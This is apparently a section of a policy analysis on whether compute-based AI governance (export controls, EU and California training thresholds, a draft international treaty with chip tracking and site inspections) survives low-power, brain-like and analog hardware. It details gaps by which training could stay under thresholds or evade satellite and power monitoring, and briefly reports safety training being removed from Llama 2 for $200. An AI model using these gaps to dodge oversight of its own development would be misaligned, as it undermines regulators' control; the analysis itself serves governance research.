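An older export control explicitly covers brain-like computers. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Since the 1990s, the Arrangement's control list has included category 4A004, which covers three unusual types of computer, including "neural computers". The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list has the same entry, although China is not a member of the Arrangement.

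The definition covers devices that mimic one or more neurons and have the "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on previous data. It sets no minimum speed, so a very weak chip could qualify.

To meet this definition, hardware must be able to learn. NorthPole and TrueNorth cannot, so neither seems to qualify. Loihi 2 can change its own weights, so it plausibly qualifies, although a strict reader could also require it to add or remove connections. A memristor array that trains itself fits well, as would most of the hardware that Hinton had in mind for mortal computation. The CL1 is hard to classify because it uses real neurons rather than hardware that mimics them.

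The entry appears to have mattered very little. No well-known prosecution or licensing dispute has depended on it, probably because hardly anyone has sold such machines in large numbers. It could matter more if learning chips became common, but because it has no speed threshold, it would treat a hearing aid that adapted to its owner the same way as a powerful AI system.

A separate Wassenaar measure for conventional computers counts only arithmetic on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. NorthPole's low-precision cores would score zero.

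### The EU and California thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". Developers of these models must publish safety information and report critical incidents, and the largest companies have further duties.

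The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

Both laws count the operations performed in training but not in ordinary use. A model that crossed a threshold on GPUs remains covered when someone runs it on a low-power chip, so unusual hardware creates a gap only if developers train models on it.

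California's wording is broader than the EU act's because it includes the word "integer". The EU act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, this definition excludes training with whole numbers, which Sarkar and colleagues have already used for a small language model. The table applies both wordings literally.

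| Training method | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on GPUs | Counts | Counts |
| Training with whole numbers | Does not count | Counts |
| Whole-number additions triggered by spikes | Do not count | Count |
| Sums of currents in a crossbar | Do not count | Probably do not count |
| Changes in living synapses | Do not count | Do not count |

Even where a law counts spikes as operations, the total depends on how the chip represents numbers. SpikingBrain 2.0's binary code, for example, needs far fewer additions than representing each number by a count of spikes.

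The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give developers two ways to estimate training computation. They can multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use, or count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. The first method requires a speed in floating-point operations per second, which an analog or spiking chip may not have. The second works better for such chips because the arithmetic in a layer's design is the same whether a GPU or a crossbar performs it. But it is unclear how to count operations for equilibrium propagation, in which a circuit settles into a solution without separate steps. SB 53 itself contains no counting method.

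Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Conversions of existing models, like SpikingBrain's, use far less than that.

Low-power hardware is unlikely to cross either threshold by itself. A 20-watt machine as efficient as IBM's analog chip in its high-precision mode would need about 6,400 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. The more serious possibility is a training method that needs far fewer operations. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in 20 years. That is a sixteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. An AI that learned as efficiently could be trained on ordinary GPUs and stay below both thresholds, even if every operation were counted correctly.

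### Do the rules assume fixed, centrally trained models?

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that current rules suit fixed, centrally trained models and fail for brain-like systems. Its main claims are that thresholds based on operations do not work for chips that compute with sparse spikes, that auditors cannot inspect weights that keep changing, and that developers cannot document the training data of a device that learns continuously from its surroundings.

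Their evidence for the first claim is weak. It rests mainly on NorthPole's 72.7-fold advantage in energy efficiency over an H100, which they present as a gain from event-driven computing that thresholds cannot detect. But NorthPole is not event-driven, and the ordinary language model it ran needs about the same number of multiplications on either chip. Neither the export score nor the training thresholds measure energy.

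Their account of the law was also out of date. They list President Biden's 2023 executive order as binding, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They cite the AI Diffusion Rule for export controls, but the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it and has now formally rescinded it.

The claim about changing weights is stronger, although the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system already includes systems that adapt after deployment. A high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment if its developer planned and documented the changes in advance. This rule works for a medical device that adjusts to a patient within known limits, but less well for a system that can learn almost anything.

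Kashif and colleagues also overstate how hard such systems are to inspect, since engineers can read the learned weights of both Loihi 2 and memristor arrays. Their claim is much more accurate for living neurons.

The thresholds assume central training. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to a model's total only when the developer does it. If a million owners each taught their device something different, that training would not count. The gap is small in practice because devices have so far learned only to recognise new objects or actions this way.

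Kashif and colleagues propose two replacement measures. The first is energy per answer on a standard test. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a GPU. This measure would help buyers compare chips, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a chip that can only recognise digits would look more advanced than one running a language model.

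The other is the share of weights that change during a given period:

weight-change ratio = weights changed ÷ total weights

If 1.2 million of a Loihi 2 chip's 120 million synapses changed between two checks, the share of changed synapses would be 1%. A sudden rise in this share could warn an auditor that a certified system was no longer the one that had passed its tests. This is useful for medical devices and vehicles, but it would miss some important changes, since a small set of additional weights can adapt a large model to a new task.

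### Changing the definitions

One reply to these objections is that governments can amend a definition faster than engineers can develop a new kind of computer. The US export rules support this. The first version, from October 2022, covered only chips with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on the A800 and kept selling to China. The bureau replaced the conditions with simpler ones a year later (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). If analog chips take as long to mature as Katti and colleagues expect, governments will have time for many more revisions.

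The training thresholds can also be changed. The European Commission can change the EU's figure and add other measures without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach warrant it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. Both thresholds are rough proxies for ability, so they still serve their purpose if a few operations go uncounted. Adding "or equivalent operations" to each would close most of the gap for spikes and analog sums.

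Low-power hardware is best at running models that someone else has trained, and redefining an operation would not help with chips used this way. Controls on a model's weights would apply whatever hardware runs it. The AI Diffusion Rule included such a control for certain models, but the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

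## What low-power hardware would do to a monitored limit on computing power

Governments can amend a legal definition of a chip, but to enforce a limit on computing power they also have to find the chips. Low-power hardware would make this harder, because electricity use and heat are part of what makes large data centres easy to find. Governments could still trace the chips through records of who made and bought them, as long as only a few factories could make them. A training method that needed far less computation would weaken the limit more, because dangerous training could then fall below it on any hardware.

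### Four properties of computing power

AI development depends on computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is the easiest of these to regulate, for four reasons. It is detectable, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large buildings with large power supplies. It is excludable, since the owner of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

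Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave small-scale computing alone. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They mention neuromorphic chips only in a footnote, where they describe the chips as mainly useful for inference and likely to need the existing silicon supply chain in the short term. That description has been accurate so far, since the capable models that run on neuromorphic chips were trained on GPUs.

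### A draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, has turned these ideas into a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, which they believe could cause human extinction. People could keep using existing models. The main limits are:

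| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Prohibited above 10²⁴ operations, needs approval above 10²² |
| Further training of an older model | Prohibited above 10²³ operations, needs approval above 10²² |
| Chips outside declared sites | No cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s |
| Register of larger clusters | Due within 120 days, updated every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice and approval |
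| Making AI chips | Tracked from the factory, halted wherever tracking is not feasible |

Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 38 times as many operations as the draft would allow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would reach the chip limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The chip limit would therefore make prohibited training too slow to be practical outside declared sites.

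At the declared sites, inspectors would continuously monitor how owners used their chips. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work. If they still could not rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also restricts research into training methods that need much less computation, better ways to make AI chips, and the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips". Scher and colleagues explain that efficient chips would make a data centre easier to conceal. On a plain reading, the restrictions would cover NorthPole, Loihi 2 and IBM's analog chips. A technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which only to monitor. It could also restrict brain-inspired AI software if that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

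The draft measures chips by the same score as the US export rules, and its limit of 16 H100s equals a score of about 253,000. That would allow 158 NorthPole cards, enough to run one copy of IBM's 8-billion-parameter model but not two. By the rough count used earlier, a human brain scores between 160 and 16,000, so the limit would allow between 16 and 1,600 machines that each did as much arithmetic as a brain.

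The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes could be much stricter. A machine that stored one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need 78 times as much, so its owner would have to declare it however little power it drew. But if human-level AI needs only 100 gigabytes, as Byrnes now estimates, 12 copies would fit within the limit. Kimi K3's weights, at 1.4 terabytes, would exceed it, while Kimi K2.5's would fit if stored at 4 bits each. The draft would also need to state that weights stored inside a crossbar count as memory.

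### Signals that depend on electricity

Scher and colleagues rate how useful different signals would be to one country checking another's compliance. The table lists the smallest cluster for which they rate each signal very useful.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Smallest cluster, in H100-equivalents | Depends on high power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Buildings, substations, heat | 10,000 | Yes |
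| Electricity monitoring | Power lines, unusual consumption | 10,000 | Yes |
| Supply-chain records | Factory output, chip sales | 16 | No |
| Inspections | The chips themselves | 100 | No |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know | 16 | No |

These ratings assume chips that use about as much power as an H100. If new chips did the same work on a tenth of the power, a cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would draw as much as 1,000 do now. For a cluster of 1,000 H100s, Scher and colleagues consider satellites only somewhat useful and do not count on electricity monitoring. The other three signals would be almost as useful as before, though a smaller site would have fewer staff who might report it.

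In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that inspectors could still supervise declared sites and track new chips as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Finding undeclared sites would become infeasible first, since satellites reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts. They cite an Epoch AI search of public sources, limited to large sites, that located 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblower programmes and custody records are also likely to remain useful when developers spread training over many small clusters.

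A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce if the agreement began early. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search only for chips made before the agreement. Hardly anyone owns a brain-like chip that can run a large model, so an early agreement could track such chips from the start. If countries waited until owners had bought millions of them, inspectors would have to search for machines that use little electricity.

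Ordinary chips are also becoming more efficient, which makes electricity use a weaker signal of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and says that chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only 10 megawatts after five and a half years. Electricity use could therefore lose much of its value as a signal before analog chips mature.

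### A thousand brains on 20 kilowatts

Hardware as efficient as the brain would make the problem much worse. The table multiplies the brain's 20 watts and leaves out cooling.

| Brain-equivalents | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 kW | About 29 H100s at full power |
| 500,000 | 10 MW | Where satellite detection becomes reliable |
| 1 million | 20 MW | About 2% of the largest AI data centre |
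| 47 million | 946 MW | The largest AI data centre |

The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A country could run hundreds of thousands of brain-equivalents without using enough electricity for satellites to find them reliably.

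No existing hardware comes close to this. By the most favourable estimate in the NorthPole section, a trillion-parameter model would need about 2,600 cards and 270 kilowatts. A satellite might well miss a site of that size, but the cards would exceed the draft's chip limit 16-fold, and IBM would have a record of who bought them.

### Four futures

The table shows how well each of Sastry and colleagues' properties would survive in four possible futures.

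| Future | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient chips that need advanced factories | Much less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analog chips from older factories | Much less | Partly | Partly | Mostly lost |
| Human-level AI on gaming cards already sold | No | No | Yes, but of little use | No help with existing cards |
| Low-power training | No, for small training runs | Only if governments track the chips | Partly | Depends on the chip |

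#### Efficient chips from advanced factories

If only advanced factories could make the efficient chips, governments could still track each chip and deny it to particular buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work today because few companies are involved in making advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

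Brain-like chips could avoid some of these bottlenecks. NorthPole has no high-bandwidth memory, and its 12-nanometre process does not need extreme-ultraviolet machines. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors would need another way to identify chips like NorthPole. Kashif and colleagues propose an energy measure that could help inspectors classify a chip once they had it, but could not help them find it.

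The draft allows people to run existing models, and efficient chips would also let more people do so. Converting a model for such a chip could take little computation. SpikingBrain 2.0's main retraining took roughly 5 × 10²⁰ operations, about a twentieth of the level at which the draft requires approval.

This is acceptable only if the existing models are safe enough. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also worked on the draft agreement, still assumed in August 2026 that they were not "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor every machine able to run it, and low-power chips would make that much harder.

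*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that limits on training compute do not account for what a model gains by reasoning longer when it answers. Cheaper inference would make long reasoning affordable to more people.

#### Analog chips from older factories

The draft's definition of an AI chip covers only chips made with processes at least as advanced as 28 nanometres. It excludes Peking University's 40-nanometre memristor chip, so a cluster of these chips would not count towards the limit, however powerful it was. The technical body could propose a wider definition, but the change could not go through the draft's emergency procedure, which covers only training thresholds, cluster sizes and restricted research.

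A wider definition would be expensive to enforce. Older factories, which far outnumber advanced ones, make chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. Inspectors would have to pick out a few analog AI chips from a huge number of harmless ones. Measuring the chips' computing power would also be harder, because the precision of an analog calculation is debatable.

Even so, a chip factory is much harder to hide than a room of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if violations required less computing power, inspectors would lose track of small computing sites before they lost track of factories. Barnett thinks a new and much simpler way of making AI chips is unlikely in the near term, because manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. The low density of analog memory also gives governments more time.

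#### Human-level AI on gaming cards

If Byrnes is right that one gaming PC could run human-level AI, better chips would hardly matter. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he cites a figure of 130,000 RTX 4090s sold by early 2023, mostly to individuals. He concludes that such AI would be "abundant and ungovernable" without extraordinary measures such as totalitarian surveillance. The draft's memory limit would let one person own up to 53 of these cards without declaring them. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

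*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a 2023 forum post, considers how low a hardware limit would have to be. Its author is almost certain that a Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not run a dangerous AI, but thinks a machine about as fast as an RTX 4090 gaming graphics card probably could, given enough memory. Because people can connect small computers into large ones, the legal limit would have to be perhaps a thousand times lower than the dangerous level. Desktop computers would have to be much less powerful than a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer. Governments would also have to remove most existing computers from use, which the author admits would be a hard choice. Few governments would accept these measures, so a hardware limit could not realistically contain AI that ran on one gaming PC.

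Governments could still try to prevent anyone from creating the AI. The limit on training would work if training took a large data centre, but if Byrnes is also right that one card could train it, only the restrictions on research would remain.

#### Low-power training

The draft would limit the number of operations used in training, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person might not reach the limit. The table uses Carlsmith's range for the brain and counts 20 years of learning. The last column assumes the method would run well on GPUs, at the speed Scher and colleagues consider realistic.

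| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Operations in 20 years | Under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | 5 days |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval | 15 months |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | 126 years |

At the central estimate, the training would need approval, but a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could finish it in just over a year. At the low estimate, the training would be legal without any oversight. The table assumes ordinary GPUs, so the threat in both cases comes from the learning method. Low-power hardware would add to the threat by removing the electricity signal.

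Nobody has such a method, and low-power chips have so far learned only small additional skills. If the chips turned out to be mortal in Hinton's sense, so that nobody could simply copy a trained model to other machines, controlling hardware would become more useful.

### How much time does monitoring buy?

Few supporters of monitoring claim it would work forever. Sastry and colleagues write that cheaper chips, better algorithms and decentralised training make AI "somewhat less governable" each year. They expect that many risky abilities will eventually become available on computers that governments do not control.

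Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability, but the rate is very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Training that now needs 16 H100s would need only one after two and a half years at the slow rate, or eight months at the fast rate. Both rates are much faster than the 1.6-fold annual improvement in chip efficiency, so better algorithms are likely to erode a limit on computing power long before brain-like chips do.

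Scher and colleagues conclude that an agreement must restrict research as well as hardware. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. They think restricting research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview those researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in certain organisations.

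Barnett thinks governments would find it difficult to reverse the spread of hardware, and almost impossible to reverse progress in algorithms or the arrival of a new way of building AI. Since nobody knows when it will be too late to act, he recommends acting early.

Restricting algorithms is easier to justify than restricting efficient chips. A published algorithm spreads at once and works on computers people already own, whereas a new chip has to come from a factory that inspectors can visit. Research on efficient chips also has large benefits, such as lower electricity use and better hearing aids, sensors and robots. Tracking the chips would preserve most of those benefits, so a ban on designing such chips seems justified only if tracking fails.

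### Do large developers stay ahead?

Some researchers doubt that efficiency defeats monitoring. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including the largest developers, gets more performance for the same money.

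Suppose a company can afford 10,000 chips and a hobbyist can afford one. If chips become ten times as efficient at the same price, the hobbyist can do what once took ten chips, but the company can do what once took 100,000, so it is still 10,000 times ahead. The company will probably discover any new ability first, including dangerous ones, so regulators who watch the largest developers should see the danger before it spreads. The same applies to low-power hardware, since a 946-megawatt data centre could use it too.

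Pilz and colleagues describe conditions that would weaken large developers' advantage. Performance on some tasks reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so small developers have caught up. A large developer can also lose its lead by publishing a model's weights or having them stolen. But the biggest companies have increased their spending faster than anyone else and keep many of their discoveries secret, which widens the gap.

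Byrnes objects that the danger depends on an AI's absolute ability, not the size of the lead. An AI that could help to start a pandemic could still do so if a better AI existed elsewhere. He thinks human-level AI would be roughly capable enough to plan and carry out such an attack. Powerful organisations might have the means to protect everyone and still not do it. His example is gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which many clever people and powerful institutions have not managed to ban.

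This reply is strong where attack is easier than defence, and Pilz and colleagues partly accept it. They warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Their argument works better for computer security, where a developer with the best model can find and fix a flaw before weaker models find it. A lead in computing power is therefore a reason to expect early warning of dangerous abilities, but it is much less certain to provide protection against them.

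### Controls that do not depend on counting chips

One alternative is to control the weights of dangerous models, which would work on any hardware, but only while few people had the weights. Barnett says that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and that governments might never be able to prove to one another that they had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Safety training does not solve the problem either. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Controls on weights therefore have to start before a model is released.

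Governments can also oversee how people use AI. Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers, and AI companies already look for users who seek help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how complete such checks are. The checks also do not cover models that people run at home, and low-power hardware would make it easier to run them there.

The remaining option is to defend against harmful uses of AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that society should use the powerful computers it can still govern to prepare for risks from those outside its control. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to test for dangerous abilities and warn governments before others can reproduce them. Scher and colleagues think defence will fail against at least one technology, and may come too late even where it could eventually succeed.

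Defenders have only the time between a leading developer's discovery of an ability and its spread to everyone else. For models that run on gaming cards, the estimates by Epoch AI and Osman suggest this delay is 6 to 18 months, or somewhat longer. Governments would have to recognise the danger, develop a defence and distribute it within that time.
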